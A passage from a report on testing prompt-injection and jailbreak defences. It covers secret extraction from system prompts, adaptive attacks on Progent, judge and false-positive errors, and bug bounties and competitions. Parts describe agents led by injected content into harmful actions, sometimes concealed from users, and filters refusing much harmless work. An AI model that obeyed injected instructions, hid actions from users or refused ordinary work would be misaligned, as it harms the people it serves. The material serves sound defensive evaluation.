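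This effect was uneven across models. For the median model, testing only tool outputs understated the worse of the two rates by just 1.4 points, and a few models accounted for most of the larger errors. A deployer that writes all its own tool descriptions can reasonably rely on the tool-output figure, because outsiders cannot reach those descriptions. It can identify which entry points to test from the inventory of untrusted content it made when choosing controls.

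### Zero leaks in 15,000 attacks

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result for any control, in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets in a system prompt: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. An automated attacker built on a language model tried to extract the secrets through the chat, making ten attempts per round and learning from the answers. Deep and colleagues call these attempts prompt injections, but the attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak.

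Deep and colleagues tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. Five used a single defence that either gave the model extra instructions or screened what the user typed. After 25 rounds, all five had begun to leak, with severity scores of up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, though none had disclosed everything. Before round 300, each had reached at least 0.9, close to full disclosure. The configurations that did not leak had an output filter, ordinary application code that blocks any answer containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on these configurations, but the number of attacks is unclear because they also describe six runs of 5,000 each, or 30,000 in total.

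This result shows only that the exact text of a known secret never appeared in an answer. The filter and the software that scored the attacks both search for exact matches, so if the model disclosed a secret in an altered form, the filter would let it through and the scorer would record no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in both. The absence of recorded leaks is therefore good evidence that every answer passed through the filter and that the filter worked as designed, but it doesn't rule out leaks in altered form.

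This kind of output filter also needs a list of what to look for. A deployer has such a list for its own passwords, but not for every confidential remark in a mailbox. The filter doesn't prevent fraudulent payments or false answers either. A simpler way to protect passwords, which Deep and colleagues also recommend, is to keep them out of the prompt and let a separate service use them, so that the model has no passwords to disclose.

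A further result from Deep and colleagues weakens the claim that defences inside the model always fail. They removed the output filter from a configuration that combined all the defences, then attacked it 5,000 times. Text leaked in 23 attacks, but the highest severity score was 0.10, and disclosing even one secret scores 0.30. With the remaining defences, the model leaked fragments but no secret that the scorer could detect. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product, so independent replication would be valuable.

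### Testing checks outside the model

Checks outside the model, such as CaMeL's, depend on labels and policies that an attacker might exploit, but most of the published evidence for them comes from fixed tests. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues proposed a protocol for testing these checks with adaptive attacks.

Testers attack defences that outsiders can obtain and run, including CaMeL and Progent, on the agent benchmarks AgentDojo and ASB. The attacker knows the full policy and keeps revising the attack against the working defence. The attacker may also target the labels on data and the person who approves actions, or exploit indirect leaks of information. Testers measure the attack success rate and compare the defended agent's completed work with that of an undefended agent. They also record how much extra computing the system needs and how often it asks the user for approval, because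 a defence could otherwise score well by passing every difficult decision to a tired user.

Narisetty and colleagues first tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. The check is deterministic, but in Progent's default setup a language model writes the rules and can widen them during a task. They aimed the attack at this model. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and the researchers repeated the experiment three times.

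| Condition | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, fixed attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, fixed attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, attack designed against it | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Progent cut successful attacks to about a sixth, but the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

The last row is weaker evidence than it seems. An attack designed against Progent should succeed at least as often as a generic one, so the lower rate suggests that the attack was poor. Narisetty and colleagues think that the wording meant to deceive the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. They used a single hand-written template, although their protocol calls for an attacker who keeps optimising against the working defence. Their test was therefore closer to a fixed test by a well-informed attacker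 than to the adaptive test they specified.

The averages also include the office tasks, which could not show any benefit because no attack succeeded on them even without Progent, although the agent could achieve three of the six attacker goals when asked directly. Excluding these tasks raises the attack success rate to about 39% without Progent and about 6% with Progent under fixed attack. The proportional benefit is about the same, but a deployer who saw only the 4.2% average would underestimate how often attacks succeeded on tasks that involve payments and messages.

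### Judges, training data and false positives

AgentDojo's checks work because a successful attack changes something that software can inspect. When the harm lies in the text itself, as in most jailbreaks, a person or another model has to decide whether the attack succeeded. Geng and colleagues used a language model as the judge, then checked 100 of its decisions by hand and found 98 correct. That is accurate enough to distinguish a success rate of 11% from one of 86%, but not to measure how often a rare attack succeeds. If 1% of attacks succeed and the judge wrongly counts 2% of the failed ones as successes, the reported rate will be about 3%.

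Running the judge when there is no attack gives some idea of how often it makes this mistake. Geng and colleagues did this and found a few "successes" because some users' tasks resembled the attackers' goals.

Nasr and colleagues warn that when a model is used as a judge, an attack may exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of the defence's. They checked their successful attacks by hand to rule this out. This check removes false successes but doesn't find attacks that the judge missed, so a tester also needs to read a sample of the answers that the judge marked as harmless.

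Test results can also mislead when the test overlaps with the material used to build the defence. AgentDojo's cases and standard attacks have been public since 2024, and a supplier that trains a model on them can improve its score without making the model more resistant to new attacks. GPT-5.5's perfect score on the adapted AgentDojo tasks could reflect either general resistance or familiarity with published attacks.

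He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a mixture of standard attacks and new ones generated by a program. The model became better at resisting attacks like those in its training, but the success rate of attacks from a family it had not seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They therefore trained RETA on tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and tested it on AgentDojo's original four environments, using fixed attacks from different families than those in training.

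The most common reason a test result is useless to a deployer may be that it omits false positives. Attention Tracker, another detector in PIArena, held even the adaptive attack's success rate to about 1%. But the detector was blocking almost everything, so the model's average score on ordinary work with no attack present fell from 74% to 15%, and to zero on several datasets.

That is easy to see because Geng and colleagues measured performance on ordinary work for those datasets. They gave no such figure for the agent benchmarks, reasoning that a detector stops the task once it flags an attack. Attention Tracker's attack success rate of zero on WASP therefore has no clear meaning. Deep and colleagues also do not report how often their output filter blocked harmless answers. The filter looks for text from the system prompt, which may contain ordinary phrases that belong in a good answer.

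Benign utility is a useful substitute for a false positive rate, but the two are not the same. An agent may finish a task despite a wrongful block, or fail for an unrelated reason. The model completed 60.8% of the 97 ordinary tasks with RETA and 61.9% without it, a difference of one task. But He and colleagues read through the failures and found that the model sometimes rejected harmless details it needed and left the task unfinished. A deployer can measure false positives more directly by running a few thousand of its own past emails or requests through the control and counting how many it holds back.

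### What a test report has to state

Suppose a company is considering a filter for the email assistant that drafts replies but cannot send them. The table uses invented results to show what a usable report would contain.

| What the report states | Entry for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| The exact system | Model version, system prompt, tools and permissions, filter version and settings |
| The intended outcome | A marked customer record in the mailbox never appears in a draft to an outsider |
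| How the tester checked it | Software searched every draft for the record, and a person read 200 drafts for altered versions |
| Entry points | Email text, attachments and calendar invitations |
| Source of the cases | 200 cases written for this test, none of which the filter's supplier had seen |
| Fixed attacks | 40 of 200 succeeded without the filter, 4 of 200 with it |
| Adaptive attacks | On 100 of the cases, picked at random, 22 succeeded without the filter and 19 with it |
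| What the adaptive attacker had | The filter's documentation and a private copy to practise on, then one email per case |
| False positives | The filter held back 50 of 5,000 harmless emails |
| Ordinary work | The assistant completed 93 of 100 tasks without the filter and 91 with it |
| Who ran the test | An outside firm that the filter's supplier paid |

Each entry can change the decision. The company earlier estimated that it receives 24 hostile emails a year and that each success would cost £2,000, so every percentage point off the success rate saves £480 a year. The filter lowers the rate by 18 points in the fixed-attack results, saving £8,640, but by only three points in the adaptive-attack results, saving £1,440. Releasing the harmless emails it holds back would cost £3,600 a year. If some hostile emails reuse known attacks and the rest come from attackers who practised against the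 filter, it pays for itself only when known attacks make up more than 30% of the total, which the company could not have worked out from the fixed results alone.

The results without the filter are just as necessary, because they show how much the filter contributes. Counts are better than percentages alone because they show how much evidence there is. Separate figures for each entry point would show whether, say, all four successes came through attachments.

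A report should also list what the tester left out. This report does not cover false summaries, so it gives the company no evidence that the filter prevents them.

A deployer can fill some gaps in a supplier's report by measuring false positives on its own emails and rerunning the attacks with the control switched off. It usually cannot find out which attacks the supplier used to train the model or tune the filter, so the supplier has to disclose that. If the supplier refuses, the deployer can write new attacks, keep them private and check whether the published success rate holds for them.

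## Human red teams, competitions and bug bounties

A deployer's own attacks test only for what its staff think of, so it can also pay outsiders to attack the system. They sometimes find failures that the designers of an automated test never considered. Anthropic offered invited participants money to get past a pair of filters, and one report looked like a complete success. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which released up to 128 more tokens of an answer after a filter had flagged it. A test that only ran the filters on a list of prompts would have missed this fault.

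People also find weaknesses in the test itself. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful participants had mostly exploited the automatic grading of answers rather than beaten the filters.

Human testing is slow and hard to repeat. A company can rerun an automated test after every update, but it can't hold a contest with hundreds of people every week. Running automated tests first therefore makes sense, because the company avoids paying people to find attacks that software could have found. It can then add the attacks that people discover to its automated tests.

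### Three ways to recruit attackers

An organisation can hire a small team of experts, hold a competition, or offer a bug bounty, which pays for each valid report of a weakness. The formats overlap, but they usually differ in these ways.

| | Expert team | Competition | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | The organiser picks specialists | Anyone can enter | Open to all, or by invitation |
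| Pay | A fee or salary, whatever the team finds | Prizes for the best results | A reward for each accepted report |
| Access | Can include internal documents and a copy without safeguards | A prepared test environment | The product or a copy of it |
| Time limit | An agreed number of days | Usually a few weeks | Weeks, months or no limit |
| Success | Whatever the organiser wants to know | A rule that software can apply to every entry | A written condition for payment |

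Prizes influence what participants look for. In a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, the person with the shortest successful prompt on each challenge won $200, and the top scorer overall won $8,000. The $200 prize rewarded brevity, so it gave participants no reason to make an attack more reliable. An attack also counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. The researchers' automated attacks did not have to meet this condition, so a lower human success rate would not have meant that people were worse attackers.

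### Anthropic's filters

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen what a user types and what Claude answers. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. They are meant to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a field such as chemical or biological weapons.

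For the first trial, Anthropic recruited through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of those invited were active. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate, partly from participants' own reports, that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

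None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six. Only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest, so a different list of questions could have changed the result.

The filters in this trial also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product. The researchers then built a version with acceptable overhead, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. In the paper, they tested that version only with automated attacks, so the results from human testers apply only to the first version.

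In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. Participants had an easier task than a real attacker would, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the filters during the week.

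*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems in further bounties, again with eight questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it produced answers with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers on six or more questions.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attack queries | Jailbreaks per million queries | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
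|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150% |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| The final version, which first checks Claude's internal activations | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The clearest improvement is that the final version needs only 3.5% of the computing that the first one did. The evidence that it is also the hardest to break is weak. Participants found one high-risk jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours, and a second would have raised its rate to 10.1 per million, higher than the rates for the two systems before it. Anthropic had also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards partway through the series.

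Willison was disappointed that the first bounty asked for a single universal jailbreak, because an attack that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that a person without expertise would need reliable, detailed help with many steps to make such a weapon. Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two that lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science exam from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other.

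These are good reasons to demand breadth and detail when the danger is a weapon that takes many steps to build, but not when a single answer or action can cause the harm. If an attacker gets a procurement agent to make one large fraudulent payment, the control has failed even if the same attack never works again.

### Competitions against agents

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject was a public contest in prompt injection by email, in which entrants could revise their attacks. One of its aims was to teach people about indirect injection by letting them try it in a safe but realistic setting, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). A contest that teaches beginners will collect many poor attacks, so its average success rate is a weak guide to how well a defence works, and the best entries are more informative. Abdelnabi, Fay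 and colleagues (2025) released a dataset from the challenge in *LLMail-Inject*. A company with an email assistant can replay it as a fixed test, though suppliers may have trained on it.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has run larger competitions with government institutes and AI developers. The first of the two described here lasted a month and covered agents built on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. The organisers then built a benchmark from the results, and its attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent. The benchmark rate is higher because it draws on what participants had learned, while the 3% includes every failed experiment. A determined attacker will also reuse the attacks that work.

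The organisers called all of these attacks prompt injections. But in an example from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the attacker is the user rather than an outsider, and gets an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records. The prize pool was $171,800, and 161 people won money. Gray Swan also gave prizes for reporting harmless requests that models refused, which few other contests seem to reward.

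The later competition covered only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks, for a prize pool of $40,000. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. The results for the best and worst performers look very different depending on the unit of measurement.

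| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of 37 scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 35% | 100% |
| Success rate of 2,679 attacks that had already worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% |

A deployer who saw only the 0.5% might not expect that participants had found a way through in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

In most scenarios, an attack also counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user no sign of it in its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but only about half of those cases also met the condition on the reply. For a company whose agent pays invoices, the 16% figure matters more, because the company loses the money whether or not the agent mentions the payment.

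In other respects the contest was easier than a real attack, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, and they did not test multi-turn attacks. They also note that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. The ranking of models is probably more reliable than the rates, because the organisers hid the models' names and similar numbers of people attacked most of them.

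Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had succeeded against the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A skilled attacker may therefore already have an attack that works on a deployer's weaker model without having studied that model.

Such results also go out of date quickly. When the researchers replayed the collected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, 16% succeeded, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan plans to repeat the competition every quarter, and suppliers have begun to use its contests before release. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a Gray Swan injection arena and a public bug bounty among the outside tests of Beam, the company's first openly available model.

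### Measuring protection in hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Because this result doesn't distinguish between models, UK AISI also records how much expert time a jailbreak takes to find. For biological misuse, the time rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reports an increase from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

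The effort a jailbreak takes is a useful measure because it affects who can succeed. Needing a few hours of skilled work will deter a curious teenager, and a long series of failed attempts gives the supplier more chance to notice the account. But if the first attacker publishes a universal jailbreak, others can copy it in seconds, and protection then depends on how quickly the supplier finds out and responds.

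The figures also depend on the testers. A team that has spent two years breaking models will probably work faster on the next one, which would make the improvement look smaller than it is. A less experienced team would make any model look stronger. UK AISI limits its claim to certain models and categories of request, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* acknowledges that protection varies between companies. If testers take a long time to get help with biological weapons from one model, that is not evidence that a shop's chatbot is hard to provoke into insulting customers, or that an agent resists instructions hidden in an email.

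UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* presents five principles that form a step-by-step plan for rigorous evaluation. The institute wants evaluators to work from a clear statement of the problem, as researchers do in other parts of machine learning. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, an argument that connects test results to a decision.

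A supplier should say in advance how many hours a jailbreak must take for the safeguards to be adequate, and why. Suppose its staff need two days to notice and block a new jailbreaking campaign. If experts jailbroke the model in seven hours, the supplier would have reason to improve either the safeguards or the monitoring, even if that was 40 times as long as the previous model took to jailbreak.

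### When nobody claims the prize

A bounty may go unclaimed because the control is strong or for other reasons. The third system in Anthropic's series sent suspicious cases to a stronger filter, and no participant in its bounty found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail. However, Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A reader who knew only the bounty result would have overestimated the protection.

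The prize may also have been too small. Anthropic's first bounty paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work, and a participant who found nothing could earn almost nothing. Experts who can charge much more elsewhere have little reason to join. Participants also earned the reward for any answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger.

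Organisers can also choose the wrong people. Anthropic selected participants for their available time, experience and ethical judgment. That is sensible when the questions concern weapons, but it excludes attackers who would fail an ethics check. An open contest does not exclude them, but it attracts more beginners. In a deployer's bounty, skilled jailbreakers may also know nothing about how invoices or medical referrals work, so they may not see which false document a clerk would accept.

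A deployer can check for some of these problems by giving a few participants, without telling them, a copy of the system with the control switched off. If they can't break that copy either, the lack of successful attacks on the protected system is weak evidence that the control works. The deployer should also record how many people made serious attempts and for how long. Sharma and colleagues, for example, counted participants as active only if they had sent at least 15 queries and the filters had blocked them at least three times.

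### Who gets to see the results

Testers have good reasons for secrecy. Publishing a working attack helps criminals, and a supplier that knows the test in advance can train its model to pass. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that UK AISI would keep the details of its methods confidential and publish only selected results. The institute did not intend its evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

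Deployers often get less information than anyone else involved. After the 2026 competition, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and the UK and US government institutes received everything. The public received the test environment and 95 attacks on one open model, none of which had worked on any closed model.

Some of the developers whose models competed also helped to design or sponsor the contest, and their employees helped to write the paper. Every model failed, so the results don't look promotional, but a deployer who cannot see the attacks still has to trust people with an interest in the outcome. The same is true of Anthropic's research on its own filters.

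A supplier can disclose a lot without revealing an attack. It can state how many people were active, for how many hours and for what prize, what counted as success, which version they attacked, and whether it has since fixed what they found. A supplier that refuses to share even this gives the deployer little reason to rely on the result.

### From the model to the product

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), an American civil-liberties organisation, warned in comments on draft government guidance that assessments of a model and its guardrails may not apply to the applications built on it. It wanted suppliers to explain this uncertainty to deployers, and red teams to include subject experts and work in realistic deployment environments.

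Reflection AI's tests of Beam give some support to the warning. Beam refused or safely redirected slightly fewer harmful requests when it had search tools, and hostile instructions from the application's developer seemed to have a larger effect. The company cautions that its prompt injection scores are not directly comparable with public results on similar benchmarks, because it ran the agent with different software.

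A product can be safer than its model, as with the email assistant that cannot send email. It can also be less safe, as the fault in Anthropic's software showed, and a deployer's own code may have faults that no supplier has tested for. A successful attack on the model is therefore a good reason to assume that an attacker could control the text the product's model writes, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the product is safe.

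### When to pay for human testing

A supplier's test results are usually enough when the harm would come from the answer itself, the deployer has added little to the model, and the supplier tested the same version with the same safeguards. The museum's question-answering bot meets the first two conditions, and its staff can spend an afternoon trying to get harmful answers from it themselves. For dangerous knowledge, such as help with weapons, most deployers have to rely on the supplier's tests anyway, because they have no model without safeguards to compare the answers with.

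Paying for human testing makes more sense when the deployer has connected the model to private data or given it the power to act, because no supplier has tested that combination. The company whose email assistant cannot send expects to lose £2,400 a year, but the expected loss would be £60,000 if it has overlooked another way for data to leave. Suppose two specialists charge £5,000 to spend a few days looking for such a route. Assuming they would find any that exists and the company would close it, the test pays for itself within a year if the chance that one exists is above about 9% (£5,000 ÷ £57,600).

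The company's own staff can test the procurement agent's spending caps, so outside testers are more useful where a person makes the decision. They could submit a false but plausible invoice for a large amount and see whether finance staff approve it. The caps don't apply to payments that staff approve, so a mistaken approval could cost far more than the £6,000 an attacker could take in a weekend.

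An expert team suits both of these systems better than a public contest, which would require the company to show strangers its mailbox or payment process. A bounty becomes worthwhile later, if the product is open to the public and the company has staff to read the reports it pays for and fix the weaknesses they describe.

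## How much testing is enough

If no attack succeeds in a test, manual or automated, a high success rate is implausible, but the rate may still be above zero. More attempts lower the highest rate that remains plausible.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose each attack attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any success rate that would make this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives a limit of about 3/n, called the 95% upper bound, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failed attempts and no successes, the bound is about 1%, so up to one attack in a hundred might still succeed.

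*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this kind of arithmetic to public benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, which takes 299 clean trials, but not 0.1%, which takes 2,995.

A clean result is even weaker as evidence of improvement. Suppose a supplier claims that a new filter has cut the attack success rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. A test of 520 prompts has a 77% chance of producing no successful attacks if the claim is true and a 59% chance if the filter did nothing, so a clean result barely favours the claim.

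The bound also matters when some attacks succeed. If 4 of 200 attacks get through, the measured rate is 2%, but the 95% upper bound is about 4.5%, so a deployer who needs the rate to be below 3% doesn't yet have enough evidence.

The calculation is invalid if the supplier repeats the test until it passes. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-attempt test without a failure, so a supplier that ran the test 14 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one clean result to publish. The supplier therefore has to report every run. If the supplier repairs the filter after each failure and then repeats the same attacks, the last run shows only that the repairs worked against those attacks.

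### Attacks outside the sample

The bound applies to the pool of attacks the tester sampled from. An adaptive attacker draws from a different pool, which is why adaptive attacks succeed much more often than fixed ones.

NIST's *Technical Blog* describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. NIST and UK AISI then developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating the old attack more times would have measured its success rate more precisely, but would not have shown how vulnerable the agent was to new attacks.

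*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second figure has a wider margin of error because it allows for luck in the choice of questions, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the wider set. A deployer usually wants the second figure, since real attackers won't stick to the tester's list. But even that figure covers only attacks similar to those on the list, and an adaptive attacker may write something different.

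Results can also change abruptly during a long adaptive test. In Deep and colleagues' attempts to extract secrets from a system prompt, one defence placed security rules both before and after the rest of the prompt. It allowed only minor leaks in 276 rounds of ten attacks, then leaked nearly everything in round 277. After 2,760 attempts without a serious leak, the formula would have put the upper limit on the rate of serious leaks at about 0.1% per attempt. That limit is of little use for predicting the next attempt once the attacker has found wording that works and can reuse it.

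Official guidance is more useful for benchmarks than for adaptive tests. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide to choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective and expects to produce guidelines for other types of evaluation. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes adversarial testing of safeguards from its best-practice document on evaluations.

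### Repeated attempts and uneven averages

A low success rate per attempt offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts rarely all have the same chance of success. When NIST made one attempt at each of five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57%. After 25 attempts at each, it was 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded on every task. That the rate reached only 80% suggests that attempts nearly always succeeded on some tasks but kept failing on others.

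The average success rate after k attempts depends on how the risk is spread across tasks. If task i has success probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one success on it is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, and the tester averages this over the tasks. Suppose two agents each have 100 tasks and an average success rate of 1%. Attacks on the first agent succeed 1% of the time on every task, while attacks on the second always succeed on one task and never on the others. After 100 attempts per task, an attacker can expect to succeed at least once on about 63 of the first agent's tasks, but on only one of the second's. If that one task is paying invoices, though, the second agent is useless for its job, which the 1% average does not show.

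*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this spread to predict the success rate over many attempts from a small test. It also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as attempts increase. Suppose one attack always works on 20% of tasks and never on the rest, while another works 10% of the time on every task. After one attempt per task, the first has succeeded on 20% of tasks and the second on about 10%. After ten attempts, the first is still at 20%, but the second has reached about 65%.

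How a tester checks for success matters more when requests are repeated, because each extra answer is another chance for the check to be wrong. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests seemed to succeed 100% of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success. The rate was 50% when a language model judged the answers and 42% in an informal manual review.

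A tester can separate variation between attempts at the same task from variation between tasks by running each attack several times and reporting results by task. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of Keller and colleagues' work, describes a group of models that averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions. On one set, the models' results varied less between attempts at the same question, but more between questions, than on the other. In a security test, the same pattern would mean that a few tasks accounted for most of the failures.

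Repeating the same attack provides less evidence than running the same number of different attacks. Suppose a tester writes 30 attacks and runs each ten times, and all 300 runs fail. If each attack behaves the same way every time, the tester has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 10%, compared with 1% for 300 independent trials. The correct bound is usually between the two, but a test with no successes can't show where, because every attack gave the same result. Counting only distinct attacks is more cautious, though even these may not be independent if the tester made them all from one template.

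The number of runs each attack needs depends on the purpose of the test. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on a small model and found that a single run agreed with the majority result 92.5% of the time. It recommends at least three runs per prompt. But the majority result is the wrong measure against an attacker who can retry, because a prompt that the model refuses 17 times out of 20 still works three times.

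### When most alarms are false

Testing a filter only on hostile items also does not show whether people can use its alarms. Suppose 1 item in 10,000 is hostile, and a filter catches 95% of hostile items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million items, it catches 95 of the 100 hostile ones and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real.

Catching every hostile item would raise this share only to 0.99%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to nearly half. Lowering the false positive rate therefore helps the people who read the alarms far more, provided the filter doesn't start missing many more attacks.

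If each alarm takes three minutes to check, the million items create about 505 hours of work. A reviewer who dismisses more than a hundred false alarms for each real one may start dismissing real ones too, and the company will then stop a smaller share of attacks than the filter's 95%.

A filter can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. Checking the false alarms at £30 an hour costs about £158 for each attack caught. On the earlier estimates for the email assistant, a hostile email costs £100 on average if the assistant cannot send emails and £2,500 if it can, so this filter would pay for itself only in the second case.

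The 3/n bound applies to false positives too, so running 30,000 old messages through the filter without a false alarm would support a limit of 0.01%. Staff would need to inspect anything it flagged, in case the archive contained a real attack.

### Why layers cannot simply be multiplied

Companies often add a second filter hoping it will catch what the first one misses. If each misses 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% get through both. But if the second filter misses half of what the first missed, 5% get through. Testing each filter separately gives a 10% miss rate in both cases.

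*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often safeguards missed the same actions, using 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% alone and 1.3% when combined with one judge, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

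The judges' errors may overlap because they find the same cases difficult or because they share a weakness. Yang could not separate these explanations, and estimates that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the overlap. It is more certain that a filter's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds to other filters. An extra set of rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that the original rules and any three judges had all missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions by itself, but caught a few that three judges had missed.

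The case for combining rules with a judge is weaker than the close match suggests. The 1.3% miss rate is based on only seven misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 2.6%. The test also had no adaptive attacker. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and the rules missed 52.9% on one unfamiliar set of cases even without such an attacker.

Adding layers increases false alarms. If two filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless items and their errors are unrelated, together they block almost 2%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined seven jailbreak safeguards, separately and together. Adding up the separate results gave a prediction that the full set would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. The separate tests also underestimated how many attacks got through, wherever the experiment was precise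 enough to tell.

A deployer should test all the layers together, using the same attacks and harmless items it used to test each layer alone. Recording which layers caught each attack shows whether the deployer is paying for a layer that catches no attacks the others miss.

### From a tolerable loss to a test size

A company can work out how much testing it needs from the yearly loss it is willing to accept. It divides that loss by the number of attacks it expects in a year, then by the cost of each successful attack. The result is the highest acceptable success rate for attacks, and dividing 3 by that rate gives the number of trials it needs to run without a successful attack.

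The table applies this to the email assistant and the procurement agent. The £6,000 is the most an attacker could take in a weekend under the agent's spending caps. The procurement agent's other figures are invented for the example.

| System | Hostile attempts a year | Loss per success | Tolerable yearly loss | Highest acceptable rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant that cannot send | 24 | £2,000 | £2,400 | 5% | 60 |
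| Email assistant that can send | 24 | £50,000 | £2,400 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| Procurement agent with spending caps | 100 | £6,000 | £5,000 | 0.83% | 360 |
| Procurement agent without caps | 100 | £500,000 | £5,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |

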